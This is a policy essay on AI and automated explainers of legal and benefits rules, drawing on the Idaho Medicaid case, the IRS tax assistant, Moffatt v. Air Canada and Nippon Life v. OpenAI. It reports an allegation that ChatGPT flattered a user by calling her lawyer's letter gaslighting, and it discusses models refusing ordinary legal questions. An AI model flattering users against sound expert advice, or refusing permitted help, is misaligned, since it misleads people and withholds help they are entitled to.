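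In July 2011 the state changed the program, and many budgets fell. The letters gave the new amount but no reason for the cut, according to Midpage's case summary. The state called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represents the people who sued. Federal courts blocked the cuts, and in 2015 an appeals court held that a notice must contain enough detail for someone to prepare a defence.

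The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows how hard it was to get such a notice. The court had already rejected two versions and now rejected a third, which let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change, without writing anything more. If someone else told her that a man had become better at dressing himself, she could record the change and just tick the box. The man would learn that his score had changed but not whose word she had relied on, so he couldn't answer that person's claim. The judge suggested separate boxes for what an assessor had seen herself and what she had verified another way, with a space to explain how.

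The state did attach the calculation, with an amount for every answer, but participants still lacked a reason they could dispute. Today an assistant could compare two years' calculations and within seconds find the line that had changed. That would have helped these families, though the assistant couldn't have found out why the assessor had changed her answer.

People who appealed could get a higher budget only if they needed it for their "health and safety", but no law or regulation defined the phrase. The manager who reviewed the appeals used her own judgment, and the state didn't tell people why it had turned them down. No assistant could have explained this rule correctly, because nobody had written it down. The judge ordered the state to put it in writing.

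Having to explain the program also forced the state to reveal how flawed it was. The state started with the records of 3,512 participants, but so much data was wrong or missing that its software could use only 733 of them. It had never checked how many people received too little, although its own staff estimated 10% to 15%. Earlier, when staff still reconsidered budgets on request, 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up. The people who asked for a review probably had better cases than most, but with so many budgets rising, the state needed to fix the program as well as write clearer letters.

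The booklet that assessors used to score people was also a commercial secret. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that it would lose sales if people copied the booklet, and that people would learn which answers to give. The state let participants look at parts of the booklet but not use it at an appeal hearing, so they could not prove a scoring error. The judge decided that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's support outweighed the publisher's concerns, which the state could largely address by disclosing only the relevant pages and keeping them confidential.

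The case ended in a settlement that made the state's budget methods public and required a new program. For that program, the state chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, and the same dispute began again over its user's manual. Lutz (2023) reports in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that a judge told Idaho to disclose the manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another supplier. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the ruling, which called it illogical to set budgets with the scale while hiding its manual.

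The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025, a *Memorandum Decision & Order* from the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the state in contempt because it still had no new program nearly three years after the deadline. The finding rested on the state's decision to delay the change without asking the court. The judge didn't blame the state for choosing a scale with a secret manual, since nobody, including the participants' own lawyers, had thought to ask about the manual beforehand. A 2026 report by News From The States says the planned program never happened because of a court order.

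Insisting on an explanation therefore delayed a better way of setting budgets. The people who won the right to understand theirs have waited more than a decade for it, though the settlement lets them keep an older, higher budget in the meantime. An agency could avoid most of this delay by establishing what it may disclose before it signs a contract with a supplier.

### Contesting a decision or accepting it

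Good figures on how often people ask for an explanation under the GDPR are hard to find, and Article 86 is too new to have any. We can learn little about ordinary use from the court cases, because they involve people who had lawyers and pursued their claims for years. But the cases show that people who ask may get very little, and that what they get may be wrong.

The Idaho case also shows that a good explanation isn't enough for everybody. The judge wrote in 2016 that notice and an explanation "will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, told the court that most of her clients couldn't read the notice and none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. The hearings themselves took two to four hours. In the programme, 859 people had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. The judge therefore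 required the state to find a suitable helper for each person before it confirmed a cut. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, the state now trains and pays these helpers.

An assistant could do some of that work, such as reading the notice aloud, putting it in simpler words and listing the documents an appeal needs. Klossner also had to get new reports from doctors and carers and persuade them to testify. A family member with an assistant might manage this, but most of her clients could not.

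It is still uncertain whether giving reasons to people who can act on them makes them more likely to contest a decision or to accept it. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles mostly followed a chatbot's wrong answers that came with a short explanation, and a letter from a government office carries more authority than a chatbot.

But accepting a correct decision isn't a failure. Suppose an office refuses 100 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and gives no reasons. If 20 people appeal more or less at random, about two of the wrong refusals get corrected. Now suppose the office gives clear reasons, so that six of the 10 people who were wrongly refused spot the mistake and appeal, while only four of the other 90 do. The office then corrects about three times as many mistakes with half as many appeals.

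The office would see the same fall in appeals if its letters had only discouraged people from complaining. To tell the difference, it would have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed to see whether they were right.

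## Who bears the loss when the answer is wrong?

A car salesperson wants to know whether the cost of a business degree is tax-deductible and uses the Interactive Tax Assistant on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website. Users answer a fixed series of questions and then see an answer that IRS staff approved in advance. The tool doesn't use a language model. After a few clicks, the salesperson reads that the expenses are deductible.

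Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, use this example to show how an official answer can get someone into trouble. The IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts have ruled both ways, partly because of details the tool doesn't ask about. Since 2018 most employees haven't been able to deduct these costs, so the example now fits a self-employed person better. Suppose the deduction saved the salesperson $10,000 in tax and an auditor later rejects it. The salesperson must pay the $10,000 with interest, whatever answer the tool gave, and may also face a penalty, typically 20% of the unpaid tax.

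### Why the tax is still due

American courts have held for decades that informal IRS guidance can't change what a statute requires. If it could, a badly worded web page would amend an act of Congress, and two people with identical finances would owe different amounts because only one had read the page. The IRS takes the same view of the frequently asked questions (FAQs) on its website. Procedurally Taxing's *IRS Releases Update on Frequently Asked Questions Part 2* quotes the agency's statement that where an FAQ is wrong, "the law will control the taxpayer's tax liability".

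Courts can be just as strict about benefits. Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with a disability pension, asked a navy employee how much he could earn without losing it and got an out-of-date answer. He earned too much and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because Congress had not authorised the money.

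Taxpayers have a better chance of escaping the penalty. In 2021 the IRS announced that anyone who reasonably relies on an FAQ in good faith has a "reasonable cause" defence. According to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Provides Guidance on Reliance of FAQs for Penalty Protection Purposes* (2021), this defence depends on all the circumstances, above all on how hard the person tried to work out the right tax. The announcement didn't extend to the Interactive Tax Assistant, so the salesperson could still argue reasonable cause, but without that assurance. Another defence, "reasonable basis", works only with sources on an official list, which doesn't include the tool. By law, the IRS must also cancel penalties caused by its mistaken written advice, but the tool carries a warning that its answers aren't "written advice".

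In Britain, a public body that has made a clear promise may have to keep it, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. Since a 1990 case, taxpayers who rely on the doctrine against the tax authority (now HMRC) have generally had to show that they disclosed all the relevant facts and that the authority's answer was clear and unqualified. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court accepted that HMRC's booklet on tax residence could bind it in principle, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet wasn't clear enough to support their reading.

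Someone who asked GOV.UK Chat a one-line question about giving a house to their sister would probably struggle to meet that standard, although no British court seems to have decided such a case. The tax on the £100,000 gain in the earlier example could be about £23,000. LITRG reminds users that they are still responsible for following the tax rules, and advises them to screenshot the chatbot's answers. HMRC doesn't penalise mistakes that people make despite taking reasonable care, so a screenshot might help someone avoid a penalty, but they would probably still owe the tax.

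The tax was due on the gift anyway, so counting the whole sum as the cost of the wrong answer would be misleading. The damage came from the owner's decision, because with the right answer the owner might have kept the flat, or sold it and paid the tax out of the proceeds. Even a full waiver of penalties wouldn't make up for losing those options.

### Simple answers to complicated law

Blank and Osofsky call the underlying problem "simplexity", which occurs when an agency presents complicated law as if it were simple, without telling people about the complications or getting the law changed. The answers can mislead people even though staff check them all in advance and no computer invents anything, because the omissions are deliberate.

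The omissions can also lead people to pay too much tax. In another of their examples, a student wins a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and attend fundraising events. Her parents tell the Interactive Tax Assistant that the whole scholarship is payment for services, and it replies that the money is taxable. But the IRS ruled in 1977 that athletic scholarships can be tax-free, depending on whether the college would cancel the award if the student couldn't take part. The tool doesn't ask about this. If the parents report the scholarship as income, they will probably never find out that it might have been tax-free.

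Richer taxpayers can pay a lawyer to find the 1977 ruling and write an opinion that may protect them from some penalties if the IRS disagrees. People without advisers are more likely to take the tool's answer as the law. Blank and Osofsky therefore argue that people without advisers bear more of the risk. They overpay when the answer is too strict, and they have weaker defences when it is too generous.

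The agencies can reasonably reply that an answer that is right for most people and takes ten minutes to get may well do more good than a complete one that hardly anybody finishes. Officials told Blank and Osofsky in 2021 that "people don't read", and had user tests in which some people read an answer and then asked a question it had already covered. IRS staff answered only 11% of calls that year, and the printed guides can run to hundreds of pages.

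Some officials also argued, much less convincingly, that users didn't really rely on the tools and that approved answers couldn't be inaccurate. The Interactive Tax Assistant had more than five million visits in 2020, and it can't help millions of people without influencing what they do.

Since then it has become harder to get help from a person. The IRS went from about 102,000 workers to 74,000 during 2025, and taxpayers who needed help in the 2026 tax season often struggled to get it, according to AP's *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone* (2026). The IRS runs a chatbot for people with tax debts or overdue returns. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that audits the IRS, found that the chatbot gave too little information in 29 responses and for 44 keywords or questions. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that the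 IRS had no performance measures for its chat tools.

Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies should be bound by statements that every user gets in the same words, if the user reasonably relied on them. They wouldn't extend this to answers that depend on what the user enters, because people could type in false facts to get the answer they want. In both cases, they would protect people who reasonably relied on the answer from penalties. A chatbot built on a language model is hard to place in this scheme because it can word its answer differently for two people who ask the same thing. But protection from penalties would still work if the user could download the conversation, and the government would lose only money it has little justification for collecting from people who followed its own tool's advice.

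### An airline and its chatbot

A company can less easily disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's answers. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of when their ticket was issued, but linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

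In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal for small disputes found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

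The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. Still, the tribunal's reasoning counts against the view that a link to the correct page is enough. Official chatbots depend heavily on such links, and evidence suggests that few people open them. Governments can reply that an airline may give away its own money, but a tax official can't waive tax that Parliament or Congress has imposed. That is a good reason for courts not to cancel the tax, but a legislature could still set up compensation for people misled by an official tool.

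A warning next to the chatbot might have weakened Moffatt's case, because he had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. But disclaimers don't always protect a company. Under British consumer law, for example, courts can disregard a notice that treats consumers unfairly. A disclaimer that covers every answer is also not much help to users. Landlords couldn't tell from New York City's warning not to treat its chatbot's answers as legal advice that the answer about housing vouchers was wrong.

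### The settlement that ChatGPT helped to reopen

In the largest dispute so far over an assistant's legal help, the plaintiff is the user's opponent. Nippon Life, an American insurer with a Japanese parent company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March (Nippon Life, 2026). The account below is mostly the insurer's, and no court has tested it.

In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life, accepting a payment and giving up any further claims. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and it answered that she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

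The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. According to the insurer, she filed dozens of motions and other papers across the two cases, all with ChatGPT's help, and cost it about $300,000.

One filing cited a federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway* that doesn't exist. The Illinois Supreme Court did issue a decision of that name in 2011, and it also concerns an arbitration clause, so a litigant who checked only the name could easily have felt reassured.

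ChatGPT's legal suggestion had some basis. Federal rules let people ask a court, usually within a year, to set aside a judgment because of fraud or new evidence, and Dela Torre filed just before the year was up. Her lawyer overstated the procedural obstacle when he said "impossible", though he was right about the outcome. The more troubling allegation is that ChatGPT judged his honesty from a single letter and told an unhappy client what she seemed to want to hear, which gave her a reason to reject an expert's answer.

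Nippon Life makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- It helped her abuse the court process.
- It practised law in Illinois without a licence.

The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in the state.

To prove interference, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced the breach. OpenAI replies that a program that predicts words can't know or intend anything. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its own product and monitors how people use it. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, because a law textbook can help a litigant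 without intending anything. A better objection is that ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can read a lawyer's letter and accuse him of manipulation. Nippon Life's claim also has a timing problem. By its own account, Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for legal help four days after she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it in October.

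### Where information becomes advice

Unauthorised practice of law means doing a lawyer's work for someone else without a licence. People may represent themselves, but Kalish thinks a friend who drafted Dela Torre's motions would clearly have broken the law. In Illinois, the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious one to apply to OpenAI, but Nippon Life relied only on the Attorney Act. Illinois courts have read "practice" broadly enough to cover drafting legal papers and giving clients legal advice outside court.

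Non-lawyers may usually give legal information, but not legal advice. California, for instance, lets paralegals retrieve information but not advise. "The charge applies to incomes over £35,000" is information. "Your income is £36,000, so you will have to pay" applies the rule to a particular person's situation, which is the usual sign of advice. A court clerk handing out a leaflet can easily avoid giving advice, but an assistant gives it whenever it answers a user who describes their situation and asks what to do.

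For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts, nearly all in the United States, how a chatbot should answer realistic questions from lay people. The experts generally preferred answers that gave information and helped users find the right questions to ask, rather than definite legal judgments. Some wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions about the facts. Vals AI's benefits tests suggest that this would improve the answers, but it also brings the conversation closer to legal advice.

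A strict line between explaining a rule and applying it would leave users to apply the rule alone. Some people would learn from that, but many homeowners went wrong at this step even with their insurance policy in front of them. The government doesn't observe the line consistently. One official told Blank and Osofsky that the agency's tool would never tell users they were eligible for anything, while the Interactive Tax Assistant tells people whether their own expenses are deductible.

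### Who may give legal advice?

When Nippon Life sued, New York's legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The public would lose nothing from a ban on pretending to be a lawyer. But the bill as introduced, Senate Bill 7263, would also cover substantive answers that an unlicensed person couldn't lawfully give, and a chatbot's owner couldn't escape liability just by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The owner could be liable even if the chatbot correctly told a tenant which defence to raise.

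Regulators can also act against false claims. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The case concerned what the company had promised, so it would not have applied to a provider that described its tool honestly.

Licensing laws protect people. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court defended the licensing restriction as a safeguard against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", as Kalish recounts. A licensed lawyer has passed exams, must keep clients' secrets and can lose the licence for serious misconduct. A client can also sue a negligent lawyer, who often has insurance to pay the claim. None of these protections applied to Dela Torre's conversations with ChatGPT.

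The same laws also shield lawyers from competition. In the mid-1800s, many American states let almost anyone practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Later in the century, companies began to compete with lawyers by doing legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from practising law. Less competition tends to mean higher prices, and many people who can't pay those prices get no legal help.

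Some states have relaxed their rules on who can provide legal help. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory "sandbox" that lets approved businesses offer legal services the usual rules forbid, including some provided by non-lawyers, while the regulator watches for harm. Arizona now licenses paraprofessionals to represent clients in certain kinds of case, and Alaska lets trained community workers give some legal help under a legal-aid organisation's supervision. New York has been less willing. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted trained volunteers to advise people sued over debts on how to fill in a simple answer form. In 2022 a federal judge barred the state from prosecuting them, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025 and sent the case back.

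England and Wales have long been more permissive. Anyone may give general legal advice there, and only certain tasks, such as conducting a court case for somebody else, are reserved for authorised people. Many people's legal needs still go unmet, so letting non-lawyers and chatbots give advice clearly isn't enough to reach them, though it may be necessary.

### Paying for mistakes, or refusing to answer

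If providers had to pay for wrong answers, they would have a reason to test their assistants on the questions people ask, but also a reason to stop answering them. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time on a type of benefits question, and one wrong answer in 20 leads to a successful claim for $1,000. The expected cost is $1 per answer, far more than a free service can earn from it. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the 98 people in every 100 who get the right answer, because the provider doesn't have to compensate them if the assistant refuses to help.

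There is little direct evidence of what providers would do, but this kind of caution already exists. In 2023 Cheong and colleagues had to write some of their sample answers themselves because OpenAI's models tended to refuse to give detailed legal advice. A provider can also keep answering and shift the risk to the user. The insurer Nippon Life says OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but alleges that ChatGPT still gives legal help to anyone who asks. If both claims are true, users get the same answers as before but are in a weaker position when an answer is wrong.

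Refusals would do the most harm to people with complicated or urgent problems and no solicitor. Mistakes are most harmful in answers about denied benefits or eviction, so a cautious provider would stop answering those questions first and go on explaining how to renew a driving licence.

A narrower liability rule could avoid much of this. A provider might be liable for misstating a rule it could have looked up, or for advertising accuracy it had never measured, but not every time a user left out a decisive fact. It could earn some protection by publishing its error rates for each subject and giving users a record of the conversation. This would give the provider a reason to fix the errors it is best placed to find, while still encouraging users to describe their situation fully.

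Even a good liability rule probably wouldn't make people less dependent on assistants, and it might make them more so, since people have less reason to check an answer if somebody else will pay for the mistake. But it could give them better grounds for their trust. A client who can't judge a solicitor's advice knows that the solicitor has something to lose by getting it wrong, which is the kind of reason for trust Hardwig had in mind.

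It would not help the swimmer's parents. They followed an answer that may have been too strict, paid the tax and never heard about the matter again. To sue anyone, they would have to know enough about the rule to suspect they had lost something.

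## Do AI explainers reduce the pressure to simplify the rules, and who controls them?

The IRS tool hid the complicated part of the rule on taxing athletic scholarships from the swimmer's parents, so they had no reason to complain to Congress about it. AI assistants could do the same on a much larger scale. When people struggle with a rule, they complain, which gives whoever wrote it a reason to keep it simple. If an assistant handles the difficult parts for them, the complaints may stop, and legislators and companies could then add conditions with little opposition until hardly anyone could manage the rules without an assistant.

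AI explainers would reduce the pressure to simplify rules only if complaints restrain rule-writers and assistants remove enough of the trouble to reduce those complaints. For that to do harm, rule-writers must then use their freedom to add complexity, and the additions must make life harder for people without an assistant. The closest precedent is American tax software, which was used for most of the country's tax returns long before chatbots existed.

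### Tax returns after the pencil

Computers produced 13% of American individual tax returns for 1987, 67% for 1997 and 89% for 2006. In *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), Zelenak argues that Congress used to spare ordinary taxpayers difficult calculations because they would have objected loudly, and that software removed this restraint.

One of Zelenak's examples is the alternative minimum tax, which makes people work out their tax a second time with fewer deductions and pay whichever amount is higher. Congress introduced the first version in 1969 to tax rich people who were paying almost nothing. The tax applied to 20,000 taxpayers in 1970, 1.3 million in 2001 and 4 million in 2005, most of whom were not the very rich people it was meant for.

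The other example is the phase-out, which gradually takes away a tax break as income rises. Phase-outs were rare until the 1980s, but in 1997 alone Congress created a child credit, two education credits, a student-loan deduction and several other breaks, each with its own phase-out. Phase-outs also hide the real tax rate. Under a 1986 provision, someone in the affected range who earned another $1,000 paid $280 at the official rate of 28%, plus $50 because the extra income reduced their other tax breaks. The real rate on that $1,000 was 33%, while people with much higher incomes paid 28%.

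Tax software does the sums instantly, but Zelenak argues that it leaves the taxpayer with a "black box". Someone who bought a hybrid car for the advertised tax credit might learn only when filing that the alternative minimum tax had cancelled it. The return would be correct, but a working understanding includes knowing what would change the result, and the buyer couldn't have seen that in advance. Zelenak also objects on political grounds that "taxation without comprehension is as inimical to democracy as taxation without representation."

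Zelenak concedes that nobody could prove software caused any of this. The alternative minimum tax spread mainly because Congress cut the ordinary income tax in 2001 and 2003 without adjusting the alternative tax to match. An anecdote does support the theory. A writer for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, once asked a congressional staffer why people would put up with an especially complex measure. The staffer smiled and replied, "Turbo Tax."

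Later events provide mixed evidence. A 2017 law cut the number of people paying the alternative minimum tax from about five million to about 200,000, although nearly everyone was using software by then. In 2025 Congress created deductions for tips, overtime, car-loan interest and older people, each with a phase-out.

Complexity also has causes unrelated to software. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites a study of American laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that significant laws passed when different parties controlled Congress and the White House were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under a single party. Legislators who distrust the president spell out more detail. It seems most likely that tax software permits complexity that politicians already want for other reasons.

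### Why benefits may be different

The theory is weaker for benefits, because claimants' complaints never restrained governments much. Moynihan and colleagues showed in Wisconsin that politicians often choose the level of burden, and a difficult form can hold down spending without anyone voting for a cut. If an assistant helped more eligible people complete the form, the government would have to pay them or openly tighten the rules.

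Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Medicaid and SNAP in the United States will adopt stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and that states are giving some of the extra work to AI. AI may help these rules last, though it didn't cause them. A state that can process the checks cheaply has less reason to ask Congress to drop them.

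A few people now propose tying new rules to automation. Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends that some regulations of AI companies take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance. That seems reasonable for a company that can buy the tools. Applying the same approach to claimants would be much harsher, because a rule that is easy to follow with an assistant could be impossible for someone without one.

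### Free File and Direct File

Tax software also shows what a company may do when it makes money from a complicated system. In the early 2000s, the Bush administration proposed that the IRS offer free online filing. ProPublica's *TurboTax Maker Intuit Will Leave Free Tax Filing Partnership With IRS* describes how the industry, led by Intuit, lobbied against the plan. The IRS agreed not to build its own system in exchange for the companies offering free versions of their software to most Americans, under a programme called Free File.

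The companies then made the free versions hard to find. Intuit added code that hid its Free File page from search engines, according to ProPublica's *Inside TurboTax’s 20-Year Fight to Stop Americans From Filing Their Taxes*. ProPublica also reported that H&R Block told its customer service staff not to send people to the free site unless they were calling specifically about Free File. A 2007 slide for Intuit's board, quoted in ProPublica's *The IRS Tried to Hide Emails That Show Tax Industry Influence*, recommended focusing on "'good enough' to fight off government encroachment".

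After these reports the IRS dropped its promise not to compete, and H&R Block and Intuit later left Free File. In March 2024 the IRS opened its own free service, Direct File, to taxpayers in 12 states, and 141,000 people used it. In 2025 nearly 300,000 people used it across 25 states, according to 20somethingfinance's *IRS Ends IRS Direct File*. That November the IRS told the states that Direct File would not be available in 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Direct File won’t happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025) reports that users had rated it highly, while tax preparation companies and Republicans had sought to end it.

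The government had a case for closing Direct File. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that few people had used it and that the private sector could do better. The Treasury put the program's cost at $41 million for the 2024 tax year, or at least $138 per return, according to Postal Employee Network's *FYI* (2026).

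Spending $138 per return is a lot for simple returns, but much of the cost of tax software is fixed, so the figure mostly reflects how few people used Direct File. If three million people had used it on the same budget, each return would have cost about $14. The IRS partly blamed the low numbers on misinformation about whether the service would survive. Its own evaluation found that most users had a positive experience (Shaw, *Most Direct File Users Had Positive Experience This Tax Season*).

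Intuit, which makes TurboTax, has little reason to want a simple tax code. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation* reports that TurboTax handles more than twice as many returns as its two nearest competitors combined, and that the cost of encoding the rules keeps new competitors out. Direct File, a public tool, wouldn't have simplified the tax code either. Like TurboTax, it made complicated rules easier to live with. A public tool removes the profit motive for complexity, but it still reduces complaints, which lowers the pressure to simplify the rules.

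AI assistants differ from tax software in several ways. Tax software works well because its inputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic and the facts are already in digital records, as *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Arithmetic can't settle whether a landlord acted reasonably, so an assistant will spare people less of that kind of complexity, and they will keep complaining about it. Users can also easily paste the same letter into a second chatbot, whereas switching tax software means re-entering a year's finances. Finally, a taxpayer can ask an assistant why the hybrid credit disappeared. The answer may be wrong, but tax software in Zelenak's time had no good way to handle the question.

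### Software that reads the fine print

Companies write their own contracts, so they can respond to a new tool faster than a legislature can. Arbel and Becher predicted in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that language models would read contracts for consumers. These "smart readers" could put terms in plain words, adapt the explanation to the reader, interpret clauses and rank the contract against others.

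*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in The Regulatory Review, shows how an early model reduced a paragraph on governing law and "severability" in a tablet's licence agreement to a few sentences. One explained that the rest of the licence still applies if a court strikes out part of it. The summary helps the buyer understand the clause, but ranking sellers by their terms could do more to change it, because a buyer who sees that a competitor offers better terms can buy there instead.

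Not everybody would have to use the software, because an "informed minority" of readers may be enough to make sellers compete on their contract terms, according to a summary on Arbel's website. Suppose a company earns £30 from each customer, and an unfair cancellation clause would bring in another £2. The clause pays only if it drives away fewer than one customer in 16, since 15 customers at £32 bring in the same as 16 at £30. If 10% of customers use the software and leave when they see the clause, the company should drop it, and the other 90% benefit without having read anything.

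This protection disappears if the company can tell who uses a smart reader, because it can then offer fair terms to those customers and keep the clause for everyone else. Arbel and Becher also warn that sophisticated companies could test different wordings until a popular assistant summarises a bad clause as harmless. Judges and legislators might also assume that consumers now understand their contracts and relax existing protections too early.

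Tests since then have mostly examined the summaries. Arbel and Becher's own follow-up found that language models shortened contracts by 49% and made college-level text readable for an 11-year-old, according to Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*. The models kept most of the essential information but sometimes misstated legal terms or misled the reader. In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024), 100 people either read privacy policies directly or used an AI agent, and those with the agent understood more and felt more confident. Neither study measured whether companies improved their terms, and nobody else seems to have done so.

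Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, predicts that companies will respond to AI assistants with vaguer grounds for refusing claims, combined with stricter deadlines and demands for documents. An assistant is good at attacking a clear exclusion because it can quickly come up with three reasons why it doesn't apply. It does worse with a phrase like "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", where the answer depends on facts the landlord holds.

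If that is right, contracts will become harder to understand in the part that matters most to the customer's case and easier in the part an assistant handles well. Someone without an assistant would be more likely to miss a deadline. But the prediction rests on news stories and economic reasoning, and we can't yet blame the technology for vague contracts, which existed long before it.

### Cheaper complaints and second opinions

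Hoffman also describes Svetlana, a New York tenant whose building's laundry machines had been broken for two years. Days after she complained, her landlord raised the rent from $1,389 to $1,395 a month, an increase few people would pay a lawyer to dispute. She had ChatGPT draft a letter that cited the rent-stabilisation code and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed.

So assistants might increase the number of complaints, the opposite of what the complexity argument predicts. The number has plenty of room to rise. Hoffman cites figures showing that fewer than 1% of Americans whose insurers denied claims under Affordable Care Act health plans in 2023 appealed, and that most of those who did appeal won. If 20% of them appealed, an insurer would have a much stronger reason to write a rule it can apply correctly.

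Complaints lose some of their force when they take little effort to write, because a well-drafted letter used to show that the sender was serious. Companies can also use AI to respond. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that advanced AI won't by default get consumers the legal outcomes they want at lower cost. When both sides can produce more arguments, each may just have more to answer. Svetlana's letter probably worked partly because a housing agency stood behind it, and her landlord would worry less about an agency with a backlog of 50,000 AI-written complaints.

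The same technology can help governments find rules that don't make sense. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) proposes using computers to extract the structure of regulations, keep an inventory of them and track how they build up over time, while leaving interpretation to people. Schneier and Sanders give a simpler example, an insurance bill that repeats a list of disasters many times but leaves one disaster out of one copy. They add that Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative rules since 2020. A tool like this only finds the problem, and a legislature that wanted the complexity can ignore what it finds.

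Assistants can also make people less dependent on professionals. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 for their report *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026). Of the 1,428 who'd had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of those users shared their conversations with the researchers.

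Some people used chatbots to check on their own lawyers. One pasted in their lawyer's email and asked for it in "normal person language". Another asked whether it was acceptable that their solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. A third asked if a conveyancer should have requested the mortgage funds "without my consent" (Hilborne, 2026, *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*).

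Hardwig thought laypeople should let experts judge their objections, but these clients previously couldn't form any. A client who understands the email can ask the solicitor a better question, and the solicitor can still answer it. But the chatbot may encourage suspicion of good advice, as ChatGPT allegedly did when Graciela Dela Torre asked if her lawyer was gaslighting her. JUSTICE hasn't yet assessed how good the chatbots' replies were, so nobody knows how many of the suspicions were fair.

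Only 6% of the chatbot users, or about 14 people, had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everybody else. That is reassuring about dependence, but people who use several sources don't necessarily check one against another. Someone may have asked a friend first and then trusted the chatbot. Chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but the survey can't show whether they used the chatbot instead of a solicitor or couldn't have afforded one anyway.

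### When one company supplies the model

GOV.UK Chat runs on a private company's model, so the British government depends on a supplier for a service that explains government rules. The supplier could raise its prices, change how the model behaves or retire it. Alaska's court staff had to recheck their chatbot's answers whenever the model changed, and any government would have to do the same.

This dependence seems manageable so far. Trendall reports that GOV.UK Chat started with the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The government owns the guidance and the tests, so it could replace the model. A small charity without its own test questions would find the switch much harder, because it couldn't tell whether the new model was worse.

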